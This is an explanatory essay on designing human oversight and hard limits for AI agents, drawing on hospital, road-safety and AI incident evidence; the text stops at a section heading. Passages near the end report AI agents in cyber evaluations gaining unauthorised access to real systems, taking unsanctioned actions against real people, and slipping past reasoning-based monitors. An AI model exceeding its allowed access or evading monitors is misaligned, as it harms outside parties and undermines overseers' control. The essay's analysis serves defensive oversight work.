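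A deployer can't assume that a product's limits are switched on. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's documentation, *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*. When turned on, it restricts the commands the agent runs but not its file tools or connected services. Unless the user changes the settings, those commands can still read most of the computer, including files that hold credentials. In a sandbox like this, the PocketOS agent could still have read the stray token. It would have had no direct connection to Railway, but the permission settings determine what happens when a command requests a new connection, and the limit is soft if a user can allow the connection with one click.

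According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a rule that forbids a tool applies in every mode, even the one that skips nearly all prompts. Anthropic recommends that mode only for isolated machines. A company that knows some of its developers bypass permission checks can use such rules to forbid a few dangerous actions for everyone.

### How limits go wrong

People avoid limits that are too tight. At one children's hospital, staff used the dose limits on infusion pumps for only 46% of infusions. Hughes, Cole and Tims (2024) found in *Optimizing the use of dose error reduction software on intravenous infusion pumps* that updating the limits increased their use and reduced alerts more than any other measure. In Cincinnati, staff ran 13% of infusions without the limits, partly because the pumps' software didn't list many of the fluids they needed. The share of work done outside the limit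 is a better measure than a log of blocked actions, which will look reassuringly short if people have switched the limit off.

A limit that is too loose is harder to notice. Knight had a cap that kept order prices within 9.5% of the market price, but orders within that range can still do enormous damage, and the cap didn't apply to the 212 orders that caused the loss. A limit that hasn't blocked anything for a year may be guarding against a rare error, or it may be useless. The organisation can find out by testing it with a known error.

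Gaps between systems can let an action through by one route when another route would block it. Railway had long given customers 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its dashboard, but the interface that programs use deleted data at once. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS incident, another customer lost a volume this way. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's help forum, an employee explained that the 48 hours applied only to the dashboard. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced on 1 May that the delay now covered both the dashboard and the program interface. A designer can avoid such gaps by placing the limit at the last point that every route passes through, which for deletions is the storage system. The SEC similarly faulted Knight for having no adequate control immediately before its orders left for the market. Isolation can also have gaps,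 such as when somebody connects a test environment to live systems by mistake.

Emergency overrides tend to become routine. An organisation needs some way to lift most limits, but it can keep the override exceptional with a few rules:

- Somebody other than the person whose work is blocked has to lift the limit, away from the approval screen.
- The override covers one job and expires by itself.
- The person who lifts the limit records the reason, and a manager reviews it within a few days.
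- Nobody can lift certain limits alone, such as the one that protects the backups.

If the same reason keeps coming up, the limit needs changing. In one month in Cincinnati, a single newborn accounted for 75% of pump alerts. Such clusters mostly involved patients who needed unusually high doses of painkillers and sedatives, often at the end of life. A separate limit for these patients would spare nurses hundreds of warnings without raising the maximum for other newborns.

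### Choosing a value and changing it

Kuitunen's team started from ordinary practice. They set each soft limit at 1.1 times the highest usual dose, which left room for rounding, and then tested it with both correct doses and errors. None of the correct doses caused a warning. A hard limit needs a second number as well, the smallest action that could cause serious harm. A reasonable way to choose the first value is this:

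1. Find the largest legitimate action of the past year and multiply it by 1.1.
2. Estimate the smallest action that could cause serious harm.
3. If the first number is below the second, use the first as the limit. If it isn't, no single value will work, and the largest jobs need a separate procedure.
4. Before switching the limit on, run last year's ordinary actions and all known errors through it.

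The factor of 1.1 comes from drug doses, so for other uses it is only a starting point.

Suppose a hospital's agent deletes duplicate patient records and has never needed to delete more than 180 in a day. Adding 10% gives a daily limit of 198. If the agent deleted the wrong records, staff could rebuild about 500 in a day by phoning patients, so the limit leaves a good margin. Then the hospital merges with another and has 5,000 duplicates to clear, far more than staff could rebuild. The hospital should keep the daily limit at 198 and clear these as a separate job, with a freshly tested backup and a person in charge. The number of records staff can rebuild will change with staffing, so the hospital should estimate it on the low side. Staff may also check the agent's work less carefully once they know about the limit, much as some drivers take more risks with better brakes.

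The Joint Commission's *Optimizing smart infusion pump safety with DERS* (2021), an alert from the main American hospital accreditor, passes on a recommendation to update pump limits every quarter and adds that frequent alerts may mean the limits need review. Quarterly reviews of their limits seem sensible for AI agents too, with an extra review whenever an agent gets a new model or new permissions.

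Lowering a limit should be easier than raising it. After a near miss, a manager can lower the limit the same day and deal with the inconvenience later. Before anyone raises it, someone should examine a sample of the blocked actions, as the Cincinnati researchers did with 20 of theirs. If 15 of 20 sampled actions were real errors, the limit is working, but if 15 were legitimate, the organisation has good reason to raise it, provided that the new value passes the same tests and stays below the smallest action that could cause serious harm.

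## Designing the review that remains

Even good limits let some errors through, such as a wrong dose below the maximum, and people still have to find them. But once limits rule out the worst results, an organisation can stop asking reviewers to check every step and give them work that people do better.

### Work that people should keep

People should approve plans instead of single steps. Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single commands, and a plan gives them more to judge. Suppose the merged hospital's agent has to clear 5,000 duplicate records. A manager can't usefully approve 5,000 deletions one by one, but can read one page on how the agent identifies a duplicate, which records it will leave alone and how staff can restore the deleted ones. Approval does little if the agent then departs from the plan, so the hospital should turn the plan into a temporary hard limit,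 for example by giving the agent's account access only to the records on the approved list.

The manager should also be able to change the plan. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) argue that reviewers who can only let a system proceed or stop it may be especially prone to automation bias, tiredness and a lack of courage. They compare a driver who can accept or reject one route with a driver who helps choose the route from the start.

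Appeals are another good use of people's time, because the person appealing often has evidence that the system lacked, such as a missing payslip. Errors are also more common among appeals, and people miss a smaller share of errors when errors are common. A reviewer may read hundreds of files without meeting an error if 1 in 1,000 decisions is wrong, but will meet one every few files if 1 in 5 appeals is justified. Many people never challenge a wrong decision, though, so appeals can't be the only check. Whoever approved the original decision shouldn't hear the appeal.

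People also need to handle cases outside the rules, such as a patient who needs more than the maximum dose. A case can go to a person automatically when a value falls outside the range the software was built for. The software won't recognise every unusual case, so staff also need a way to take such cases out of the queue themselves.

Finally, somebody has to decide whether the system should run at all. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) separates oversight of single outputs from oversight of a system's performance across many cases. In its hospital example, a radiologist corrects one report, while a clinical lead can suspend the AI for the conditions it gets wrong. The clinical lead needs figures from many cases and time away from reviewing individual ones. A recent trial with doctors found that someone working through cases one at a time may not notice that the system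 is failing.

### Doctors working with a failing AI

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, npj Digital Medicine, November 2026) reports the trial. Forty-eight physicians, 18 of them final-year medical students, each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. They were told the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but the researchers had edited its advice to be right for 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the picture of each sound also came from a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

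The physicians' accuracy fell from 81.45% in the first block to 58.33% in the last. In the last block the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians caught 58.33% of its errors, and guessing would have caught 50%. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 37.5% said they had noticed.

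Half of the physicians, chosen at random, had to give their own answer before they saw the AI's, and could then revise it. This didn't make them more accurate. In the last block they were right 52.08% of the time, against 64.58% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Results varied widely within each group of 24, so the margin of error on that gap is about 14 points, which is larger than the gap itself. The trial therefore doesn't show that answering first does harm.

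This group's first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, so these physicians could still classify the sounds, but they gave up correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the 96% figure led the physicians to doubt themselves instead of the system.

The trial has several limits. Nearly half of the participants had no professional experience, although experience made no difference to the results. They heard sounds in a quiet room, with no patient to examine and few other details. Everyone met the blocks in the same order, so the order may have affected the results, and the mismatched pictures make the last block hard to interpret. Real systems may also fail more slowly or erratically, which would probably be harder to notice.

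### Radiologists in the MASAI trial

People and AI did much better together in MASAI, a Swedish breast-cancer screening trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other, an AI system first scored each mammogram's risk. Two radiologists then read the riskiest 7% or so, and one read each of the rest.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that screening with AI found 338 cancers, compared with 262 without it. False alarms were almost equal, at 772 with AI and 765 without, and radiologists did 44.2% fewer readings when they used AI.

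Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026) published the final results in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The main measure was the rate of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. This met the trial's aim of showing that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, but the difference is too small to show that it was better. Screening with AI found 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% for the standard procedure, and both correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer.

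The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only about 11 fewer found between screenings. Some of the extra cancers might therefore have been found at the next screening anyway, or never have caused harm.

The radiologists' role differed from that of the doctors in the heart-sound trial. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, and the AI determined how many did. It also gave them a risk score, which they saw from the start, and marks on suspicious areas, which stayed hidden until they turned them on at the end of the reading. They could take a difficult case to a meeting of two colleagues.

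They often disagreed with the AI. They were told to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of the 655 women the AI put in that group. Recalling all 655 would have added about 400 women to the 1,110 who were called back.

But the AI in MASAI worked well throughout, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists would have noticed a failing one. Its good results may owe as much to a reliable AI as to the way the radiologists worked with it. Skill alone doesn't seem to be enough to catch an AI's mistakes. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

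### What the reviewer sees

A reviewer needs evidence that doesn't come from the AI's own account. If an agent proposes to pay a supplier, the screen should show the original invoice and the bank details already on file, because the agent's summary may repeat the agent's mistake.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 online workers decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or ask for more research. They could open the two documents behind each verdict, and they found these more useful than anything else on the screen, whether the AI was right or wrong. When the AI also gave a written explanation, they used the documents less. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, people followed links to sources only 22–28% of the time. The review screen should therefore show the evidence by default, and the AI's explanation only when the reviewer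 clicks to see it.

Explanations are a popular remedy for automation bias, but they can instead make people agree with the AI more. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people judged used-car prices with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations led them to follow the advice more often, whether or not it was right. Their decisions still became more accurate overall, as expected when most of the advice is right. In an older study, explanations did little to protect clinicians from bad advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that clinicians were 61.7% accurate with biased AI predictions and 63.9% accurate when explanations were added, a difference that could be chance.

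Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate AI assessments of a car, one based on its photos and the other on its specifications. People followed the advice more when the two agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement didn't make the advice more likely to be right. A designer shouldn't present two outputs of one system as if they confirmed each other.

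Explanations help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the answer took less effort than doing the task from scratch. A general account of why a contract looks risky doesn't meet this condition, but an explanation that points to a specific clause does, because a reviewer can read the clause in seconds.

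### When the reviewer sees the AI's answer

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's is a form of cognitive forcing. According to *AI Watchdog*, earlier research found that cognitive forcing reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did in one-off decisions. The heart-sound trial found no such benefit, and neither did Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate*.

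In one trial, 70 clinicians diagnosed written cases and scored 85% when the AI went first, 82% when it went second and 75% with their usual resources. The 3-point gap between the two orders could be due to chance, since the trial was designed to detect a gap of 10 points. When clinicians went first, the AI seemed to copy them. In a sample of cases, its supposedly independent answer included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Software that offers a second opinion should therefore store its answer before it receives the reviewer's.

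An independent first answer is still worth collecting, because it can reveal a failing system even when no single reviewer notices the failure. Suppose reviewers working alone are right on 75% of yes-or-no cases, and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 90% accurate, they will disagree with it in 30% of cases. The disagreement rate rises to 45% if the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, and to 75% if the AI is always wrong. A program can track this rate and alert whoever has the power to suspend the AI.

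The organisation doesn't need a first answer for every case. With 100 first answers a day, the margin of error on a 30% disagreement rate is about 9 points, so a jump to 45% would usually show within a day or two. The same answers help show whether reviewers are losing their skill.

### How many cases each reviewer gets

The number of reviewers an organisation needs is easy to estimate:

reviewers = cases per day × minutes per case ÷ (60 × hours of review per person per day)

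Reviewing 1,000 cases a day at five minutes each takes 83 hours, or about 11 full-time reviewers working 7.5 hours each, with no allowance for breaks or hard cases. If each person can realistically review for six hours, the organisation needs 14 reviewers. If one case in ten takes half an hour, the work takes 125 hours and the organisation needs 21, not counting cover for holidays or illness.

An organisation with three reviewers has 18 hours of review time a day, enough to give each of the 1,000 cases 65 seconds or 216 cases five minutes each. The second option is usually better if hard limits prevent serious harm in the other 784. The reviewers should take the cases where an error would matter most, those near a decision threshold, and a random sample to catch unexpected problems. If the other 784 also need review to prevent serious harm, the organisation has to hire more reviewers or let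 the AI handle fewer cases.

Checking everything quickly is also unpleasant. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan et al., 2025) describes workshops in which participants had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline answers and on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshops were small and measured participants' experience, not how many wrong grades they caught.

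### Power to refuse without penalty

A reviewer with the authority to refuse may still be worse off for using it. McClune (2026) argues in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you* that organisations penalise the person who overrides the system. This is an opinion piece, but Gaube and colleagues also warn about productivity targets that reward quick acceptance. If a reviewer has to close 80 cases a day and each refusal takes 20 minutes of paperwork, approving a doubtful case is easier than refusing it.

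Refusing should take a reviewer no more effort than approving, and both should count equally towards any target. Someone other than the reviewer should make the correction. A manager can discuss a pattern of false alarms with a reviewer, but shouldn't punish a single refusal made in good faith.

The reviewer also needs a safe way to refuse. Holding a supplier's payment for an hour rarely hurts anyone, so a reviewer who has doubts can hold it. But if refusing an AI's treatment plan leaves a patient untreated, the reviewer will feel pressure to approve it, so the hospital needs a fallback, such as a doctor on call who can write another plan.

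### Whether a second person checks separately

Two reviewers who work independently and each catch half of the errors will together catch 75% if either can stop an action. If each also wrongly rejects 5% of correct actions, together they will reject nearly 10%.

Two people with the same training and file will rarely be fully independent, but the second can at least decide without seeing the first one's answer. The EU's two-person rule for biometric matches requires separate confirmation for this reason. In the MASAI trial, however, the second radiologist could see the first one's assessment, as is normal in the region where the trial ran (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*).

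In ScreenTrustCAD, another screening study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any mammogram that the AI scored above a set risk level went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had flagged it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that this did better than conventional reading. The design also protects against automation bias in the first reading, since the radiologists can't defer to a result they haven't seen.

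Checking every case twice doubles the number of reviewers needed, so most organisations can afford a second check only for their riskiest cases. The MASAI breast-screening trial similarly kept double reading only for the roughly 7% of women judged to be at highest risk.

### Training, warnings and rotation

Training is the most common remedy, but it is probably not enough by itself. In the Pakistani trial, physicians with 20 hours of training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. All of them had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. Practice on the system's own past mistakes seems more useful than a general lesson about bias, because it teaches reviewers where to look for errors.

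The evidence on warnings is limited. A general reminder that the AI can be wrong is easy to add, but no recent trial seems to show that it increases the share of errors reviewers catch. Hospital staff overrode more than nine in ten soft-limit warnings on infusion pumps. A warning about a particular case gives a reviewer a reason to look harder at that case. The risk scores in the MASAI trial did this, but the trial didn't test them separately from the rest of the procedure.

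Rotating reviewers could plausibly help, since the testers in Anthropic's trial caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session. However, there seems to be no recent trial of rotation among people who review AI. A large organisation could run one by moving half of its reviewers to appeals or other work every hour, leaving the rest on their usual shifts, and comparing how many seeded errors each group catches.

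## Testing the design, investigating failures and assigning responsibility

Any review process will miss some errors, so an organisation needs to know what happens when its reviewers miss all of them. It can find out before launch by rehearsing the deployment with every approval granted and every warning ignored, and checking whether serious harm results. Car makers do something similar in crash tests, where the car hits a barrier without braking.

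No law or standard seems to require such a rehearsal, and nobody seems to have published a trial of one. The idea is an inference from the Safe System approach.

### The all-approvals rehearsal

The rehearsal has five steps:

1. List the serious harms the deployment could cause, and the limit that should prevent each one.
2. Build a copy with the same permissions, limits and software versions as the live system, but with invented records and no route to real people, money or networks. Check that separation before starting.
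3. Replace the reviewers with a short program that approves every request and dismisses every warning. Leave all alerts unanswered for as long as the real system might go unwatched, such as a four-day holiday weekend.
4. Run a normal workload and every known error. Then send the most harmful commands the agent's account allows, from all copies of the agent at once, without waiting for the AI model to produce them.
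5. Let staff return and repair the damage with their usual tools, and record what they can't restore in time.

The deployment passes if no serious harm remains and every limit has blocked or delayed at least one command. Without the second condition, a deployment could pass simply because no command had tested its limits.

Suppose a hospital tests an agent that can remove at most 198 patient records a day, all of which go to a holding area for thirty days. In the rehearsal, the agent removes 792 records over a four-day weekend, and staff restore them all on Tuesday. Testers then send a command that overwrites the allergy field in a record instead of deleting the record. If the cap counts only deletions, the agent can overwrite every patient's allergies, and the holding area will contain none of the old values. The hospital has to withdraw the agent's permission to edit that field, or count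 every change toward the cap and keep the earlier versions.

Some deployments can't pass the rehearsal because their limits cover only part of the danger, but it still helps to show how good their reviewers need to be. Suppose a hospital runs 10,000 past prescriptions through its dosing software, approves every recommendation, and finds 4 that would have caused a serious overdose despite the dose limit. If the hospital will tolerate 1 such overdose per 10,000 prescriptions, its pharmacists have to catch at least 75% of these errors (1 − 1 ÷ 4). But 4 is a small count, and the true average could plausibly be 10 per 10,000, which would require them to catch 90%.

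The rehearsal can find only harms that somebody has listed. It is a poor test for patterns of discrimination, and for chatbots, where the harm depends on how a real person reacts. It also misses the harm done when limits on the system block legitimate work. A pass applies only to the copy on the day of the test, and the live system may have a different setting that nobody has noticed.

### Limits depend on people too

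Hard limits don't depend on a reviewer's attention, but somebody still has to set them up correctly. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the partner that built the test environments had left those environments connected, and neither company knew. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions.

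In September, Anthropic (2026) disclosed a fourth incident, which its first search had missed. It happened in January, about six months before Anthropic discovered the problem. Regular testing shortens such gaps. If a limit fails at a random moment, it stays broken on average for half the interval between tests, or six months with yearly tests and three and a half days with weekly ones. Anthropic now asks its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

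The July review also shows why a rehearsal shouldn't wait for the model to misbehave. Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs and found break-ins in six, or about 1 in 23,500. At that rate, 300 rehearsals would have only about a 1% chance of producing a break-in.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on the configuration of the test environment as "a single layer of defense". Anthropic has added a monitor that blocks suspected escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person. It makes sense for the monitor to act before anyone reads the alert, because Anthropic also found that staff had wrongly dismissed some automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

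A second barrier helps most when it uses different evidence from the first. Anthropic later tested its monitors on the incidents and found that the new live ones reliably caught the behaviour. But the monitors that review models' written reasoning after the event for sabotage and recklessness would have missed the incident that worries the company most, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. A monitor that watches network traffic need not rely on the agent's description of what it is doing. Anthropic tested the live monitors on incidents it already knew about, so they may do worse on the next one.

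In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a different problem with agents it had deliberately given internet access for a cybersecurity test. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project, and the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

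The maintainer's refusal is a good reason to keep human review, because a person stopped something that no technical barrier had. But the maintainer didn't work for AISI and had no part in its safety plan, and one success doesn't show how often reviewers would catch such actions. AISI says that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested "on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and didn't reconsider soon enough as models became more capable. Staff must now justify internet access for each evaluation, and AISI wants evaluations to limit in advance what an agent could do beyond its task.

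Both organisations were testing models without some of their usual safeguards, so these incidents don't show how often an office agent would behave this way. The lesson about limits also applies outside laboratories, because an office can misconfigure a connection just as easily.

### How Sweden investigates fatal crashes

Since 1997, Swedish road authorities have studied every fatal road crash in depth. The Swedish Transport Administration's *Data Collection* explains that investigators reconstruct what happened before, during and after the crash, and ask why it was fatal. The team includes specialists in vehicles, road design, traffic engineering and behaviour. Its findings often lead to immediate changes, such as a new guard rail, a lower speed limit at a junction, or the removal of roadside rocks and trees.

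In *Analytical Approaches in Vision Zero*, Larsson, an adviser at the Swedish Transport Agency, describes a truck that leaves the road because its driver has fallen asleep. Many investigations would stop there and recommend ways to change drivers' behaviour. Larsson keeps asking why. The driver was tired because he needed money and had taken an extra shift beyond the legal hours. His employer had no system to prevent this, and the law didn't require one. To explain the injury as well as the error, Larsson also asks why a rigid lamp post stood so close to the road, and finds that the design rules allowed it.

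Each chain of questions in Larsson's example ends with lawmakers, whom an investigator has little influence over. Sweden's OLA method focuses on what the participants can change. The name is a Swedish acronym for objective data, list of solutions and addressed action plans. The Swedish Transport Administration's *OLA* (2010) describes a process in which road authorities, vehicle makers, police, transport companies and others first agree on the facts. They then discuss solutions without looking for a scapegoat, and each signs a published plan of what it will do and when. Signed plans can still be weak, and many of the measures in early plans were ones the participants would have taken anyway.

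A similar review would work for AI incidents. The table applies the review's questions to the case of the tired hospital administrator who approved the deletion of original patient records. The answers are invented.

| Question | Possible answer |
|---|---|
| Why was the harm serious? | The agent's account could erase the backups as well as the records |
| Which limit should have prevented it, and when did somebody last test it? | The old system had a holding area, but nobody set one up when the hospital replaced it |
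| What could the reviewer see? | A command with no list of affected records, after 59 harmless requests |
| Would other reviewers have approved it? | Seven of ten colleagues approved a similar request |
| Where else could the same fault do harm? | Two other agents have the same permissions |
| What kept the harm from being worse? | A clerk noticed missing records and stopped the agent |
| Who will change what, and how will they test it? | The database manager will withdraw the permission by Friday, then attempt a deletion |

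To find out whether other reviewers would have approved the request, the hospital has to place a similar one among their real cases, because people who know about the incident will say they would have noticed the problem.

Investigators also need to be careful about relying on the agent's own account. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, partly because the models had repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in their reasoning. Anthropic then ran experiments that changed the evidence the models saw, and concluded that they had recklessly disregarded signs that the systems were real. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about what a model believed based only on what the model said.

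Investigators may also need old logs. Anthropic identified the January incident in August, about seven months later. A deployer that kept its logs for only six months, the AI Act's minimum, could have lost the evidence. The logs should also record the model version, instructions and permissions in force, so that investigators can reconstruct what happened.

### Reporting serious incidents under the AI Act

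Under the EU AI Act's *Article 73*, providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities that supervise the market. These are incidents or malfunctions that lead, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
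- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider normally has 15 days to report the incident after becoming aware of it, 10 if someone has died, and 2 if the incident disrupts critical infrastructure. It must then investigate and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause. Deployers that identify a serious incident must inform the provider and the authorities.

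The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives two main purposes for the reporting duty: to warn authorities early about harmful patterns and to make providers accountable. An authority that receives reports from many hospitals may recognise a fault that each hospital would attribute to bad luck.

It is unclear when the reporting duty in Article 73 takes full effect. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, and that date may still stand. A law firm's summary, Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, describes the postponement as covering sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 73 is in a later chapter. But the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part, so few providers are likely to have to report incidents before December 2027.

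Swedish investigators, who don't work for the car maker, examine every road death, even when nothing malfunctioned. Under Article 73, the provider investigates its own system, although authorities can follow up. The Article also leaves out near misses, which are errors that were stopped before they did serious harm. Near misses are more common than disasters and can reveal the same weaknesses. After the summer's incidents, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, urged AI companies to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate or review the most serious ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has since signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its four incidents.

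### Vision Zero's rule of responsibility

Vision Zero has a rule for who must act when someone makes a mistake. Tingvall and Haworth set out its three parts, which in shortened form are:

1. The designers of the system are always ultimately responsible for its design, operation and use, and so for how safe it is.
2. Road users are responsible for following the rules that the designers set.
3. If users fail to follow the rules because they lack knowledge, acceptance or ability, or if injuries occur, the designers must do more to prevent deaths and serious injuries.

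The Swedish Transport Administration uses "designer" broadly, to include transport companies and their customers, whose demands can influence how fast drivers go. By the same reasoning, the designers of an AI deployment include the provider, whoever grants the agent its permissions, and a manager who sets a reviewer's daily quota.

The rule mostly concerns who has to prevent the next accident. In *Responsibility ascriptions and Vision Zero* (2006), the philosopher Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist distinguishes this forward-looking responsibility from the backward-looking kind, which involves blame. A driver who speeds past a school and hits a child deserves blame, but it is the road authority that can build a speed bump there, even if it did nothing wrong.

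Organisations often do the reverse and focus on the person closest to the accident. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called that person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator takes the blame for a failure they had little control over, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

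The aftermath of the fatal Uber crash in Arizona partly fits this description. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her share of the blame is no reason to overlook Uber's removal of safeguards.

The hospital administrator would be a clearer case, because they made an honest mistake and hadn't chosen the agent's permissions. If the hospital dismissed them, their replacement would have the same screen and could still erase the backups.

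The law doesn't always put responsibility on designers either. Between 1997 and 2009, Sweden tried to make designers formally responsible for preventing serious injuries (Belin and Tillgren, 2012). The attempts ran into conflicts of interest, partly because road administrators would bear the costs while all road users would benefit, and the government declined to legislate. Vision Zero's rule therefore remained an ethical principle with no penalty for breaking it.

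The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes providers liable for some of the harm caused by defective software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, injury, property damage or loss of private data caused by a defect, without having to prove negligence. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as income lost through a wrongly refused benefit, so people with those losses have to rely on an appeal or on national law.

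### Does protecting reviewers make them careless?

If designers take the blame for every failure, reviewers may feel that their own care no longer matters. Grill and Nihlén Fahlquist argued in 2012 that this can happen when a safety device, such as a collision-avoidance system, continuously takes over part of the driver's task. An alcohol interlock seems less likely to have this effect because it only checks the driver before the journey. A hard limit that prevents backups from being erased also doesn't interfere with the reviewer's ordinary work, but software that corrects the reviewer's decisions all day may be more likely to weaken their sense of responsibility.

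The usual reply is that more responsibility for one person doesn't have to mean less for another. A reviewer who sells approvals or never opens a file is still guilty of misconduct, however good the limits are. *Vision Zero for system designers*, from New Zealand's transport agency (NZTA), cites Scandinavian research which found that deaths would fall by only about 50% if every road user obeyed the rules. This strongly supports better design, but it also means that individual care could prevent about half of the deaths. An organisation that stopped expecting care from its reviewers would lose a great deal of protection.

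Punishing honest mistakes gives people a reason to hide them. American aviation tries to encourage honest reporting while keeping discipline. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover crimes or accidents. An organisation could offer its reviewers similar terms, with no penalty for a lapse they report promptly and ordinary discipline for fraud or deliberate neglect.

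Responsibility can also become unclear when two organisations work together, as happened with Anthropic and its testing partner. Anthropic then planned the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". A deployer can likewise test a supplier's limits itself, whatever the contract says.

### What an auditor can ask for

A policy document that promises meaningful human oversight is weak evidence that a deployment is safe. A regulator or auditor can instead ask for four kinds of evidence and the results of the latest all-approvals rehearsal.

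| Proof | What it should contain | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measured catch rates | Results for each type of error, with the number of seeded errors, the false alarms and the date | Recalculate one result from the raw decisions |
| A list of limits with test dates | What each limit prevents, its current value, what enforces it and the last command it refused in a test | Choose a limit and watch staff test it |
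| Near-miss records | Errors that people or limits stopped, and what the organisation changed afterwards | Compare the records with the system's logs |
| A named owner for each limit | Somebody with the authority and budget to repair it | Ask the owner when the limit last changed and why |

An auditor can combine the catch rate with the near-miss records to estimate how many errors got through:

errors missed = errors caught × (1 − catch rate) ÷ catch rate

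If reviewers stopped 50 real errors last year, they probably missed about 50 more if their catch rate is 50%, or about 200 if it is 20%. An organisation that can account for only ten of those 200 doesn't know what happened to the other 190. These estimates assume that real errors are as easy to spot as seeded ones. Real errors may be harder to spot, in which case reviewers missed more.

A low number of recorded near misses can mean that a system rarely goes wrong, or that nobody writes them down. If the log shows that a payment limit blocked 30 transactions and none of them appear in the near-miss records, the auditor should ask who looked at those transactions.

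The owner of each limit on an AI agent needs the authority to enforce it. If a database manager is responsible for the backups but can't stop another department from giving an agent access to them, the organisation has decided whom to blame for a failure without giving that person the power to prevent it. The auditor can ask each owner to describe a time they refused a request to loosen a limit, and what happened next.

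## A worked example: AI decisions on welfare benefits

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to review existing claims. Every claimant receives €1,200 a month, and the system makes 1,000 decisions a day on whether to raise, keep or cut a payment. These numbers are illustrative.

On an ordinary day the AI makes 1,000 decisions, cuts 100 payments and gets 1% of its decisions wrong. To keep the sums simple, we assume every error is a wrongful cut, so 10 of the 100 cuts are wrong. Staff spend 90 seconds approving each decision, or 25 hours a day in total. They catch 20% of the errors, so 8 people a day lose money they should have received. Then a faulty update makes 30% of decisions wrong. If staff still catch 20% of the errors, 240 wrongful cuts take effect on the first day.

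Something similar has happened without AI. HMRC, the UK tax authority, pays Child Benefit to families living in the UK, and in 2025 it used airline passenger data to look for claimants who had moved abroad. According to the National Audit Office's *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), experienced staff in the pilot had first checked payroll records for signs that a claimant still worked in the UK. HMRC dropped this early check for the full rollout because it had only temporary staff. It also suspended payments as soon as it opened an enquiry. Of the 23,794 claims it suspended, 59% turned out to be eligible.

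### Limits on each cut
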